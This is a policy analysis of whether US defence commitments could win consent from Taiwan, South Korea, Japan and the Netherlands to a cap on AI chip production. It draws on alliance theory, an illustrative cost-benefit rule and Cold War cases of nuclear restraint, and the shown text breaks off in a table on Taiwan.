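# US Security Guarantees as the Price of Allied Consent to Limit AI Chip Production

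## What would a chip cap ask of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for training and running large artificial intelligence models. The American company Nvidia sells the best-known ones to data centre operators. Training the most capable AI systems takes thousands of these chips, and some researchers who fear disaster from such systems have proposed that governments limit the supply. A chip cap is an agreed limit on how many AI chips, or how much total AI computing power, the world's factories may produce in a given period.

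The United States could not cap AI chip production by itself. American firms design most AI chips, but they are made mostly in Taiwan and South Korea, in factories that depend on machines and materials from the Netherlands and Japan. All four governments also look to the United States for protection, and all but Taiwan have defence treaties with it. Washington might therefore seek their consent by offering firmer defence commitments, nuclear assurances, weapons, cheaper troop deployments or access to American AI. No government has publicly offered that trade, so it remains hypothetical. How much Washington would have to offer depends on what each of the four would give up.

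### How an AI accelerator is made

Nvidia produces the vast majority of AI chip designs, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A fabrication plant, or fab, then builds the circuit layer by layer on a disc of very pure silicon. For each layer, machines coat the disc with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it and etch the pattern into the surface. The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print with light of a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Japanese firms lead in the ultra-pure materials and in much of the other critical machinery, according to *Pax Silica*, an analysis of the US-led chip alliance of that name by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank.

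Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the main processors in an accelerator. Most accelerators are made with versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run.

A processor of this kind needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast memory built from stacked chips and placed beside the processor to keep the model's data close to where the calculation happens. Only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make it. The last demanding step is advanced packaging, which joins the processor and the memory stacks into one unit. Ordinary chips are packaged in China, Malaysia, Vietnam and elsewhere, but most accelerators need TSMC's CoWoS method. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, see no current alternative to it at comparable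 scale or yield.

The four governments have different kinds of leverage over this supply chain. Taiwan and South Korea control current output. If TSMC packaged fewer processors, or the memory makers shipped fewer stacks, accelerator production would soon fall. A halt in Dutch machine sales would mainly affect new fabs, while existing ones kept running. Japan has both kinds of leverage, since fabs use its chemicals continually and buy its tools when they expand. A cap would therefore need limits on ASML's sales more to stop a government outside the agreement from building replacement capacity than to hold down output in Taiwan. China is the obvious candidate, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it already has an emerging supply chain that produces some notable AI chips.

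### What a cap would limit

A cap would limit total chip production, whereas an export control governs who may buy. In October 2026, for example, Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, announced that advanced chips and AI servers would go on a list of controlled goods. Shipping restricted AI hardware to China will then become a crime, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China as part of US* (2026). Under such a rule, TSMC loses some customers but can sell the same chips to others. Under a cap, it could not make chips beyond the limit for any buyer.

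A cap differs from relocation, which changes where chips are made. TSMC is investing $265 billion in American factories, and this may shift production across the Pacific without reducing it. A cap on world output would apply to a TSMC plant in Arizona just as it would to one in Taiwan.

Suppose the producing states agree that, for ten years, the world will make no more accelerators in any year than it made in a chosen base year. Nobody has proposed this exact rule, but it gives a simple way to estimate the stakes. Factories could make at most ten base years' worth of accelerators over the decade. Without the cap, if output grew at a yearly rate g, they would make the sum of (1+g)^t for t from 1 to 10, measured in base years' worth of output. The table gives that sum for three illustrative rates.

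| Yearly growth without a cap | Ten-year output without a cap, in base years | Share of it that the cap allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.5 | 57% |
| 20% | 31 | 32% |
| 50% | 170 | 6% |

Under a chip cap, the four countries would give up only future growth, without having to close factories or lose current sales. The size of that loss depends on a forecast of growth without the cap, so each government would have reason to present a high forecast in negotiations.

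The number of chips in use can keep growing under a ceiling on yearly output. If accelerators last five years and output had been growing by half each year, the world would start the decade with working chips equal to about 2.6 times the base year's output, and that stock would climb to five times before levelling off. The ten-year example limits the number of chips, which is easier on producers than limiting total computing power. Under a ceiling on computing power, factories could make fewer chips as chips improved. If each chip's performance doubled every two years, then by the tenth year they could make only one chip for every 32 they made at the start.

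### Production in the published proposals

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that argues for halting the development of AI beyond human ability. Their draft agreement would let chip production continue if inspectors can track each accelerator from the fab to a declared data centre. Any plant that inspectors cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips until they can. They offer a complete ban on new AI chips only as an alternative if monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible, because a ban would also prevent the useful work those chips could do.

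The draft would allow an Executive Council to cap total yearly chip production, while leaving room for replacing ageing chips and for "modest expansion for approved applications". The cap is meant to stop any country from building up enough capacity to leave the agreement and race ahead. The ten-year example fits the spirit of that clause.

The council's membership should matter more to the four producers than the clause itself. Its initial members are the United States and China, with others joining as appropriate. The council would have to approve by consensus any sale of chipmaking equipment, even between parties to the agreement. On those terms, Washington and Beijing could fix the output of Taiwanese and South Korean fabs and decide which orders ASML and the Japanese toolmakers may fill. Scher and colleagues expect most other states to join once the two powers have agreed. They mention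 security as one of the benefits that could encourage states to join, with economic sanctions available where stronger pressure is needed, but they do not say who would protect whom, or against what. Still, this is the closest any of these proposals comes to offering security guarantees in exchange for consent to a chip cap.

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found production caps in only two, including the draft by Scher and colleagues. They adopt the rule that a fab must halt if inspectors cannot track it. They also argue that, in the worst case, governments could halt all new production because there are so few fabs, packaging plants and memory makers. They claim only that this is technically feasible, and set aside the legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles that are most of the problem for a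 government in Taipei or Seoul.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement rather than a cap. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state that fell short of agreed safeguards, an arrangement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belfield points out that only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea need to take an active part, and the same is true of a cap. He argues that the producers already cooperate with US export controls because they share concerns about Chinese capabilities and are allied with Washington. Those reasons are weaker grounds for expecting them to accept a cap, because it would limit their total sales, while Belfield's agreement would let them sell as much as they liked to every compliant customer.

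### What the four economies have at stake

Belfield, drawing on earlier work with colleagues, put the most advanced AI chips at under 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips by number. A cap would hardly affect the supply of chips for phones, cars and household goods, but accelerators make up a larger share of the industry's revenue than of its output.

In November 2026, South Korea exported a record $121.64 billion of goods, twice the total of a year earlier, including $62.98 billion of semiconductors, up 264.9%, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea November exports double to record on chip boom* (2026). Soha's *Không phải Mỹ hay Trung Quốc* (2026), a Vietnamese report on the same official data, puts chips at 51.8% of exports, up from about 28.4% a year earlier. Chips also accounted for about three-quarters of the increase in exports. Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports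 hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026) puts exports at about half of the South Korean economy, which would make gross chip sales equal to about a quarter of it. That estimate is crude because gross exports include imported parts and the chip share comes from a single record month.

The boom has also raised expectations in Seoul, where the Bank of Korea has lifted its growth forecast for 2027 from 2.9% to 4.1%. Park Sang-hyun, an economist at iM Securities, told Reuters that chip exports were unlikely to suffer a major shock unless investment in AI and data centres slowed sharply or the US–China conflict over technology worsened. A chip cap would deliberately cause such a slowdown in investment.

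A cap would not threaten all of this income. The November figure covers every kind of chip, and the trade ministry does not show how much comes from HBM. Part of the rise comes from higher prices. 박 (2026), in *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다*, explains that memory makers have shifted capacity to HBM, which has made ordinary memory scarcer and more expensive. Under a cap, South Korean firms could return some of that capacity to ordinary memory, though they would probably sell it at lower prices than today's.

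Taiwan's exposure to a cap comes through one company, TSMC. Its sales grew 51% in the third quarter of 2026, and it forecast 61% growth for the next quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs*. Those figures cover all of TSMC's products, but investors were watching demand for AI chips. The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China to align with US* (2026) reported that leaders in Taipei had expressed discomfort at restricting the industry that gave Taiwan the world's fifth-largest stock market. At the time, they were considering limits only on sales to China, an adversary. They went ahead in October despite their discomfort, but a ceiling on sales to everyone would be a far larger request.

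ASML, like Samsung, reported strong results in the autumn of 2026, but toolmakers depend on their customers' expansion, which a cap would stop. As an invented example, suppose fabs that make AI chips replace 5% of their machines each year and add another 20% to keep up with demand. Under a cap the additions stop, and orders for this equipment fall from 25% of the installed machines to 5%, a drop of four-fifths, while the fabs keep producing at a steady level. The actual percentages will differ, but the effect is real. The Netherlands and Japan, which make few accelerators, could therefore lose a larger share of their AI chip business than Taiwan or South Korea.

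A cap would limit how many chips are made but not their price, so if demand kept growing, each accelerator would sell for more, offsetting some of the lost sales. Nvidia sells the finished product and would be well placed to keep the gain, unless TSMC and the memory makers could raise their own prices. ASML and its Japanese counterparts would gain little because they would sell few new machines. An American security guarantee might therefore have to compensate allies for losses from a cap that benefits an American company.

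### What Washington already promises

South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have treaties that commit the United States to their defence, but Taiwan does not. None of the three treaties obliges the United States to send troops automatically.

| Partner | Instrument | US commitment | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Treaty of Mutual Cooperation and Security, 1960 | To act against the common danger, under its own constitutional processes, if someone attacks territory under Japanese administration | One year after either side gives notice |
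| South Korea | Mutual Defense Treaty, signed 1953 | To act against the common danger, under its own constitutional processes, if someone attacks South Korea | One year after either side gives notice |
| Netherlands | North Atlantic Treaty (NATO), 1949 | To treat an attack on one member as an attack on all and to take the action it deems necessary | One year after a member gives notice |
| Taiwan | Taiwan Relations Act, 1979 | To supply defensive arms and keep the capacity to resist force against Taiwan; no duty to fight | Congress can amend or repeal it |

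Unlike Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, Taiwan has no defence treaty with the United States. The Taiwan Relations Act is an American statute that leaves the president and Congress to decide how to respond to an attack, and Washington has long avoided saying what that response would be. Taiwan also controls the production step that a cap would most depend on. With the other three, Washington would be trying to win their consent by adding to a defence promise it has already made.

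### The US position on slowing AI

All of this presumes an American government that wants a cap, and the present one does not. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, called for slower AI development. President Trump rejected the idea within days, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He called the warnings exaggerated, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), and his reason for rejecting a slowdown was China. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, adds that the executive who had proposed pacing conceded that a verifiable US–China limit might be unachievable.

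Nothing since then suggests otherwise. On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would not let anyone "control" or "stifle" the technology. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation, while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* gives the word as "robust". The difference matters a little because "globalist" would single out international agreements. On the same trip he and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would keep competing for AI supremacy.

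American diplomacy with the chip-producing states also favours more production. Washington launched Pax Silica in December 2025, with Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands among its members and Taiwan as a guest. The Elcano Royal Institute interprets it as an effort to lead at the technological frontier and widen the markets that pay for it. In mid-November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a further declaration on supply chains and the protection of sensitive technology, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*. The Commerce Department tightened export controls on advanced chips to China that same week. In the most recent domestic step, on 3 December, officials met the companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists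 the deadlines they set, which cover outside auditors, internal controls and board reviews but not the number of chips anyone may make.

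## How could protection be traded for industrial restraint?

If a later American government wanted a chip cap, it could offer the four chip-producing partners protection in return for their consent. Scholars have studied such bargains for decades, mostly to explain why states form alliances and what they give up to do so. That work predates the idea of a chip cap, so applying it to one requires inference.

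### Autonomy in exchange for security

In 1991 the political scientist James Morrow argued that many alliances are exchanges between unequal partners, in which the stronger one supplies security and the weaker one gives up some autonomy. He was challenging the view that states ally mainly to combine their armies. As Miyaoka's *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model* explains, Morrow defines security as a state's ability to preserve the present settlement of the issues it cares about, and autonomy as its freedom to pursue changes it wants. A weak state can give up autonomy by hosting military bases or by giving its protector some control over its foreign and domestic policies. A chip cap would be a concession in domestic policy, because the ally would let an outside agreement limit what its factories make.

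Morrow tested his theory on 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965. He expected unequal alliances to last longer because a weak state's contribution, such as a harbour, keeps its value even if the state's army shrinks or grows. Bennett used 207 alliances from 1816 to 1984 to compare several explanations of how long alliances last, and found that the main elements of Morrow's theory had the expected effects. Chips fit poorly with the assumption that a contribution keeps its value, because as an ally's industry grows, its consent to a cap is worth more and it gives up more income.

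Japan's history suggests that an ally does not always reclaim its autonomy as it grows richer. Miyaoka points out that Japan raised its military spending and took on wider defence duties over several decades, while the area of US bases there barely changed between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s. One of his explanations is that the bases also protect Japan, because an attacker would probably hit American troops and bring the United States into the war.

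A chip cap has no such built-in benefit, and it might make an ally less safe. *Trade and asymmetric alliances* presents evidence that strong states defend weaker ones partly to protect trade with them. If Taiwan supplied fewer chips than it would without a cap, Washington might have less reason to defend it. The "silicon shield" argument, that the world's need for Taiwan's chips helps keep the island safe, raises the same worry. But the effect could be small, since the kind of cap described earlier would not cut current output and would make chips scarcer.

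### Abandonment and entrapment

Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, described two fears that pull allies in opposite directions. One is abandonment, in which a protector fails to come to an ally's aid. The other is entrapment, which he defined as "being dragged into a conflict over an ally's interests that one does not share" (quoted in Sukin and Seo, 2024, *East Asia's Alliance Dilemma*). An ally that moves closer to its protector to avoid abandonment will find it harder to stay out of the protector's quarrels.

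Researchers have usually assumed that America's Asian partners worry more about being abandoned than about being drawn into a war. The United States deals with each partner separately, so South Korea, for example, has no treaty duty to fight for Taiwan. Sukin and Seo think this view is too narrow. An ally may share Washington's aims in a war and still fear that Washington will fight it recklessly, such as by using nuclear weapons when the ally would prefer a conventional response. Beckley, in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, found that alliances have drawn the United States into fewer conflicts than many observers assume. But his finding is about the protector, so it offers little reassurance to a government in Seoul or Tokyo that fears being drawn into a war between the United States and China.

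Both fears apply to chips. If Washington came to see a cap as vital to its survival, it might treat an ally's refusal as disloyalty. It could punish the ally without cancelling a treaty, by delaying weapons deliveries, moving troops elsewhere or saying less in public about defending the country.

Accepting the cap could tie the ally to American policy on China. If China did not join, the ally would have to help stop Chinese firms from building replacement capacity, and Beijing might retaliate. The ally would then have less room to stay neutral later, though this would not yet be entrapment in Snyder's sense, which concerns conflict. If China joined on the terms that Scher and colleagues propose, Washington and Beijing would set Taiwan's output together. Officials in Taipei could reasonably worry that the two powers might also settle other matters without them.

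Snyder also observed that a firm, explicit commitment works best against an adversary, but a weak and ambiguous one gives the protector more bargaining power over its ally. If Washington gave Taiwan a defence treaty in exchange for a cap on AI chip production, and TSMC later exceeded it, Washington would have less leverage over Taipei than it has today. It could make the guarantee conditional on compliance, but Beijing might then hope that a dispute over chip counts would leave Taiwan undefended.

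### How linked bargains have worked

Issue linkage makes agreement on one matter depend on a concession in another. Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*, uses a simple model to show why linkage can succeed where separate talks fail. A president proposes a deal that either Congress or a foreign government can veto. If the foreign government would veto any change in trade and Congress would veto any change in security, separate talks on the two issues would fail. A package can still pass if Congress gains more on trade than it loses on security and the foreign government gains more on security than it loses on trade.

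This is hard to test because failed talks leave a poorer record than signed treaties. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, collected data on both failed and successful alliance negotiations, and compared those that included an offer of trade cooperation with otherwise similar ones that did not. Between 1860 and 1945, such offers substantially raised the chance of agreement. His doctoral dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, puts the increase at 36 percentage points. It also finds that states lying between two rivals suffered fewer invasions and fewer opportunistic breaches by their allies when their alliances included trade terms.

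These results support linkage in general, but in most of the bargains governments offered trade cooperation, which usually benefits both sides, to win a military alliance. In a chip deal, Washington would offer military protection in return for an economic sacrifice.

Davis (2008), in *Linkage Diplomacy*, found that Britain linked economic and security interests in both directions during its alliance with Japan from 1902 to 1923. Britain gave Japan favourable economic treatment to strengthen the alliance, though commercial rivalry limited how generous it could be. In tariff talks, where British business had more influence, Britain used the alliance as leverage to demand reciprocal terms.

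In *The cost of security*, Johnson (2015) models how a threatened state bargains with a possible defender over concessions before facing its challenger. He tested the model on policy concessions written into alliance treaties and found that states conceded more when they were unlikely to defeat the challenger alone and when the ally greatly improved their chances of winning. This suggests that Taiwan should be willing to concede the most, since it would struggle to defeat China alone and American help could change the outcome. The Netherlands, surrounded by NATO allies, should be willing to concede the least. However, Johnson's evidence concerns concessions made to gain an alliance, and only Taiwan still lacks one.

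The closest precedent for rewarding an ally for restraining an industry is the return of Okinawa to Japan, which Musgrave reconstructs from White House recordings and telephone transcripts. President Nixon wanted Japan to limit its textile exports because he owed a political debt to textile interests in the American South. Japan wanted to regain Okinawa, which the United States had occupied since the Second World War. Nixon linked the two issues around May 1969. At a summit that November, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato secretly promised to restrain the exports, and the two leaders agreed on terms for Okinawa's return.

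Sato then failed to deliver for almost two years, because textile exporters were a major part of his political coalition. In August 1971 Nixon imposed a surtax on imports, and he later told the Japanese foreign minister that 15 October was the deadline for a friendly settlement. Japan signed that day, and the Senate approved the return of Okinawa in November.

The linkage worked, but it took threats of tariffs and of further delay over Okinawa to make Sato's promise effective. A chip deal would be harder for an ally to trust, because Washington could hand over Okinawa once, whereas an ally learns whether a defence promise is good only when someone attacks.

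### Promises and threats

Washington could promise new protection to an ally that accepts a cap, or threaten to withdraw existing protection from one that refuses. Only under the threat could refusing cost the ally protection it already has. Threats seem less burdensome for Washington because a successful threat never has to be carried out, while a successful promise must be kept for as long as the cap lasts.

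American officials discussed both threats and inducements in 1971, when they wanted Taiwan to limit its textile exports. According to Musgrave, Treasury Secretary John Connally suggested threatening Taiwan and other exporters with a reduction in American forces. Another adviser had suggested offering Taiwan two or three submarines. Nixon rejected any link to security because he and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, were secretly negotiating with Beijing and did not want to disturb those talks. A president who needed Beijing's agreement to a chip cap might also have to choose between using security to win Taiwan's consent and protecting talks with Beijing.

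A threat also fails if carrying it out would hurt the protector too much. Washington wanted trade concessions from Canada in the same period but, in Kissinger's words, had "no way of dissociating" itself from Canada's defence. Snyder argues more generally that a strong ally depends indirectly on a weaker one when it needs to keep that country out of a rival's hands. This applies especially to Taiwan, because if Washington abandoned the island over a chip cap and China then took it, the factories the cap was meant to limit could end up under Chinese control.

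Lanoszka's *Atomic Assurance* (2018) gives another reason for caution from the history of nuclear restraint. Allies tend to seek nuclear weapons when they fear abandonment, so threatening to abandon them can strengthen the motive Washington is trying to weaken. Lanoszka considers economic and technological pressure a better tool. The argument applies fairly well to chips, since a government that doubts its protector has more reason to keep an industry that other countries need.

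Washington might not have to threaten its allies openly, because an ally that values its alliance highly may interpret even a polite request as a threat. Fang, Johnson and Leeds (2014) argue in *To Concede or to Resist?* that military allies are well placed to influence how a threatened state bargains in a crisis.

Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands already have US security guarantees, so Washington can offer them only additions in return for restraint, such as more troops, clearer statements or a greater say in military planning. Some evidence suggests that such additions matter. DiGiuseppe and Shea (2021) found that alliances with the United States are associated with lower military spending by the ally when Washington also sends signals of support, and that strong signals are associated with lower spending by the ally's rivals as well. These associations do not prove that the signals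 caused the lower spending, but they suggest that governments look beyond the text of a treaty.

An ally may also undervalue the protection it has. Lanoszka describes a 1977 meeting at which a South Korean nuclear scientist asked the American ambassador for the same nuclear umbrella that Japan had. The ambassador was baffled, because South Korea already had one. President Carter was then planning to withdraw American ground troops from the country, which may explain why the existing promise seemed to be valued so little.

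### An acceptance rule

Benson (2013) compares alliances to insurance contracts. If an alliance prevents a war, the partners save what the war would have cost, and they can divide that saving between them. A chip cap could be part of the division, with the ally giving up income in return for a lower risk of war. An illustrative rule, constructed for this text and not taken from the literature, shows when the ally should accept:

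(q·d − s)·L + T ≥ C

The values below are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the promise of protection holds | Varies |
| d | Fall in the yearly risk of a lost war if the promise holds | 2 percentage points |
| s | Rise in that yearly risk caused by the cap itself | 0.5 percentage points |
| L | Loss from such a war | $2,000 billion |
| T | Other payments to the ally each year | $0 at first |
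| C | Income that the ally gives up each year | $30 billion |

The term in brackets is the net fall in the yearly risk of a lost war. Multiplying it by L, the loss from such a war, gives its value in money. Suppose the ally thinks the promise has a 60% chance of holding. The expected fall in risk is then 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 percentage points, and subtracting the 0.5 points that the cap adds leaves 0.7. If L is $2,000 billion, that is worth $14 billion a year, less than half of the $30 billion the ally would give up, so it refuses.

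| Offer | q | d | T | Value to the ally per year | Response when C is $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New guarantee that the ally doubts | 0.6 | 2 points | $0 | $14 billion | Refuses |
| New guarantee that is certain to hold | 1 | 2 points | $0 | $30 billion | Breaks even |
| New guarantee plus payments | 0.75 | 2 points | $10 billion | $30 billion | Breaks even |
| Small addition to an existing treaty | 1 | 0.5 points | $0 | $0 | Refuses |

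With these numbers and no other payment, the ally would accept only if it were completely confident in the guarantee, and no government is that sure of a promise a later president could drop. A payment of $10 billion a year lowers the required confidence to 75%. If the ally's confidence, q, falls below 25%, the deal leaves it in more danger than before, even without counting the lost income.

For an existing ally (last row), a small addition to a treaty only cancels the risk that the cap creates, so the whole $30 billion would have to come from other payments. Even if the cap created no risk for such an ally, the addition would be worth only $10 billion. The Netherlands is even harder to compensate with protection, because a guarantee cannot remove more risk than a country faces. If the Dutch risk of losing a war were 0.1 points a year and the cap added nothing, a perfect guarantee would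 be worth at most $2 billion.

A threat adds a cost to refusal. Suppose the ally in the first row sees a 50% chance that Washington will punish a refusal by withdrawing support, and that losing this support would raise its yearly risk by 2 points. Refusal then has an expected cost of $20 billion a year. With the $14 billion from the promise, the total is $34 billion, which exceeds $30 billion, so the ally accepts. But the threat may also make the ally trust Washington less. If q drops from 0.6 to 0.3, the promise is worth only $2 billion, the total falls to $22 billion, and the ally refuses again.

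### Where the rule could mislead

Nobody can measure a two-point change in the yearly risk of losing a war, and few people would put a price on self-government. The answer also depends heavily on these guesses. If L were $5,000 billion instead of $2,000 billion, the doubtful guarantee in the first row would be worth $35 billion, and the ally would accept it. The rule is therefore more useful for showing what a bargain depends on than for predicting whether one would succeed.

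It also treats C as constant, but a cap would cost more each year. If output would otherwise have grown by 20% a year, producers would forgo 20% of base-year output in the first year and more than 500% in the tenth. An ally that gladly signed could have strong reasons to leave later, after Washington had already supplied much of the protection.

Competing domestic interests would shape an ally's decision. A defence guarantee protects everyone a little, while the lost income falls mainly on chip companies, their workers and their shareholders, who would have good reason to organise against the cap. Sato faced the same problem with the textile exporters. Davis (2001), in *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*, found that linking issues in farm trade talks brought in domestic groups that stood to gain and would lobby for a deal. It is hard to see which groups would lobby for a chip cap unless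 Washington offered something that particular industries wanted, such as defence contracts. Money paid to the allied government would help only if enough of it reached the people who lost from the cap.

When the United States bargains with several allies at once, the protection each can demand depends partly on what the others agree to. Suppose Taiwan agreed to limit the number of accelerators that TSMC makes and packages. That would also limit demand for high-bandwidth memory, so SK Hynix and Samsung would lose most of their extra sales whether or not South Korea signed. South Korea would then give up little by consenting. Each government would prefer to let another sign first. But a partner with little to lose could still demand strong guarantees if its refusal would allow someone to build replacement factories, as a Dutch refusal to restrict ASML's machines might.

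Sukin and Seo note that a stronger American commitment to one ally can also make another fear entrapment. A firm promise to fight for Taiwan might win Taipei's consent but convince some people in Tokyo that a war over the island was now more likely to reach Japan. Washington would then have to offer Japan more for its consent.

An ally that feared advanced AI would need a smaller payment, because it would itself benefit from the cap. If its government valued the reduction in AI risk at $10 billion a year, the effect would be the same as that of the $10 billion payment in the third row. This holds only if the ally's consent makes a difference, since it would get the same benefit from a cap that other countries imposed without it. The government would also have reason to keep quiet about its fears during the negotiations, so that Washington would keep offering to pay.

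## Did US protection persuade allies to give up nuclear weapons programmes?

During the Cold War, the United States promised to defend its allies and asked most of them not to build nuclear weapons. West Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each considered building them, and none did. Their decisions are the closest historical test of whether protection can persuade allies to limit an advanced industry. Plants that make nuclear explosives, like those that make AI chips, are few, costly and often dependent on foreign suppliers.

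A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium, which enrichment plants produce, or plutonium, which reprocessing plants extract from used reactor fuel. Both kinds of plant also serve civilian power programmes, so a government can come close to a bomb while claiming to want only electricity. Scholars call that position nuclear latency. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but the treaty lets them enrich and reprocess. The United States often wanted its allies to give up enrichment and reprocessing too.

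### West Germany

In 1954 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised that West Germany would not make nuclear weapons on its own soil. The promise helped the country join NATO the next year, but it did not rule out obtaining the weapons in other ways. In 1957 and 1958 his government discussed a joint nuclear project with France and Italy, until President Charles de Gaulle ended French participation.

West Germany had perhaps the strongest commitment Washington has ever given an ally, according to Miller (2016) in *Article Review 50*. The United States based nuclear weapons and hundreds of thousands of troops there, and a NATO scheme gave West German soldiers physical access to some of those weapons. Bonn was still interested in a bomb of its own. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that a threatened ally wants both the guarantee and the weapon because it can never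 be sure its protector will stay.

When West Germany moved closer to de Gaulle's France in the early 1960s, American officials threatened to abandon it. They also offered it a place in the Multilateral Force, a planned NATO fleet that would carry nuclear missiles and have multinational crews. President Lyndon Johnson's administration later dropped the plan, and West Germany began to consider its own nuclear weapons again. Miller infers that the West Germans cared about sharing control of nuclear weapons, as well as about troops and consultation.

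The election of September 1969 settled whether West Germany would sign the NPT. Franz Josef Strauss, the finance minister, opposed the treaty because he feared it would leave the country "boxed in", while Willy Brandt, the foreign minister, supported it. Brandt became chancellor after the election and signed the treaty, as Payne (2026) recounts in *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?* West Germany ratified it in 1975. American promises and threats had narrowed Bonn's choices for 15 years, but a different election result might have delayed the signature or prevented it.

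### Japan

China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, told American officials that Japan should have nuclear weapons if China did. In January 1965 President Johnson assured him that the US nuclear deterrent would protect Japan. Sato announced in 1967 that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them onto its territory. Japan signed the NPT in 1970 but did not ratify it until June 1976.

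The delay annoyed US officials, but President Gerald Ford's administration did not press Japan as hard as it could have, which Lanoszka attributes to diplomatic and possibly economic considerations. Ford instead offered reassurance, stating publicly with Prime Minister Takeo Miki in August 1975 that the American commitment covered nuclear as well as conventional attack. Japan ratified the treaty ten months later.

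The timing suggests that reassurance helped, though Japan had other reasons to ratify. Much of the Japanese public had loathed nuclear weapons since Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The treaty also placed few demands on Japanese industry, and Japan went on to acquire both enrichment and reprocessing plants, so it kept the ability to build the weapons it had renounced.

### South Korea

In 1971 Nixon withdrew one of the two American divisions in South Korea. President Park Chung-hee then set out to obtain missiles, dual-use technology and the material for a bomb. Hayes and Moon date this effort from 1972 to 1978 in *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. Park reportedly told his scientists to build bombs by 1977, according to a secret report to Henry Kissinger that appears in the National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea Going Nuclear, Part I* (2017). In public, he described the bomb as something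 for the future, telling *The Washington Post* in June 1975 that South Korea would have to develop one if it lost the American nuclear umbrella.

The dispute centred on a reprocessing plant that Park's government planned to buy from France. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott*, two National Security Council staff members proposed a way to stop the purchase. The American embassy would ask Seoul not to proceed and point out that the plant could endanger US help with civilian nuclear power. A US Export-Import Bank loan for South Korea's second American-built reactor was then pending. In return, Washington would support South Korean participation in a reprocessing plant to be shared by several East Asian countries, but this shared plant was never built.

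In a second memorandum, Lodal and Elliott warned that the plant would lead other governments to assume South Korea was working on a bomb. North Korea would press its allies for the same capability, they wrote, and China and the Soviet Union might see a threat to their territory.

Washington also tried to persuade the suppliers. It needed Canadian and French cooperation to keep South Korea from getting the plant, according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*. France stood to lose an export contract, and *Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers* concludes that American non-proliferation policy depended on persuading an ally not to seek such profits. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975 and dropped the French plant in January 1976.

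President Jimmy Carter's plan to withdraw American ground troops from South Korea caused a new nuclear scare in 1977, and he later abandoned the plan. Lanoszka adds that South Korean violations of nuclear safeguards continued into the early 1980s. He concludes that deterring an ally's interest in nuclear weapons is easier than eliminating it once the ally has begun to act on it.

### Taiwan

In 1966, two years after China's first nuclear test, Chiang Kai-shek's government began secret nuclear work under the cover of civilian research. Cheung reports in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons* that the government wanted the ability to build weapons quickly but did not plan to stockpile them.

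Nixon's visit to Beijing in February 1972 made Taiwan's nuclear work more dangerous for Washington, because a Taiwanese bomb could have wrecked the new relationship with China. That November, American intelligence analysts judged that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to make and test a nuclear device. They estimated that a research reactor Taiwan had bought from Canada could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year. They doubted that Taipei would go as far as testing or stockpiling, partly because it depended on the United States for its security, but they knew Taiwanese leaders were wondering how long American support would last.

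Burr (2007), in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, uses declassified cables to reconstruct how American officials repeatedly confronted Taipei and obtained a promise each time.

| Year | What American officials learned | What they demanded | Taipei's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Taiwan was discussing a reprocessing plant with Belgian and French firms | An end to the ambiguity, or US nuclear cooperation would be at risk | The foreign minister said Taiwan had dropped the plant |
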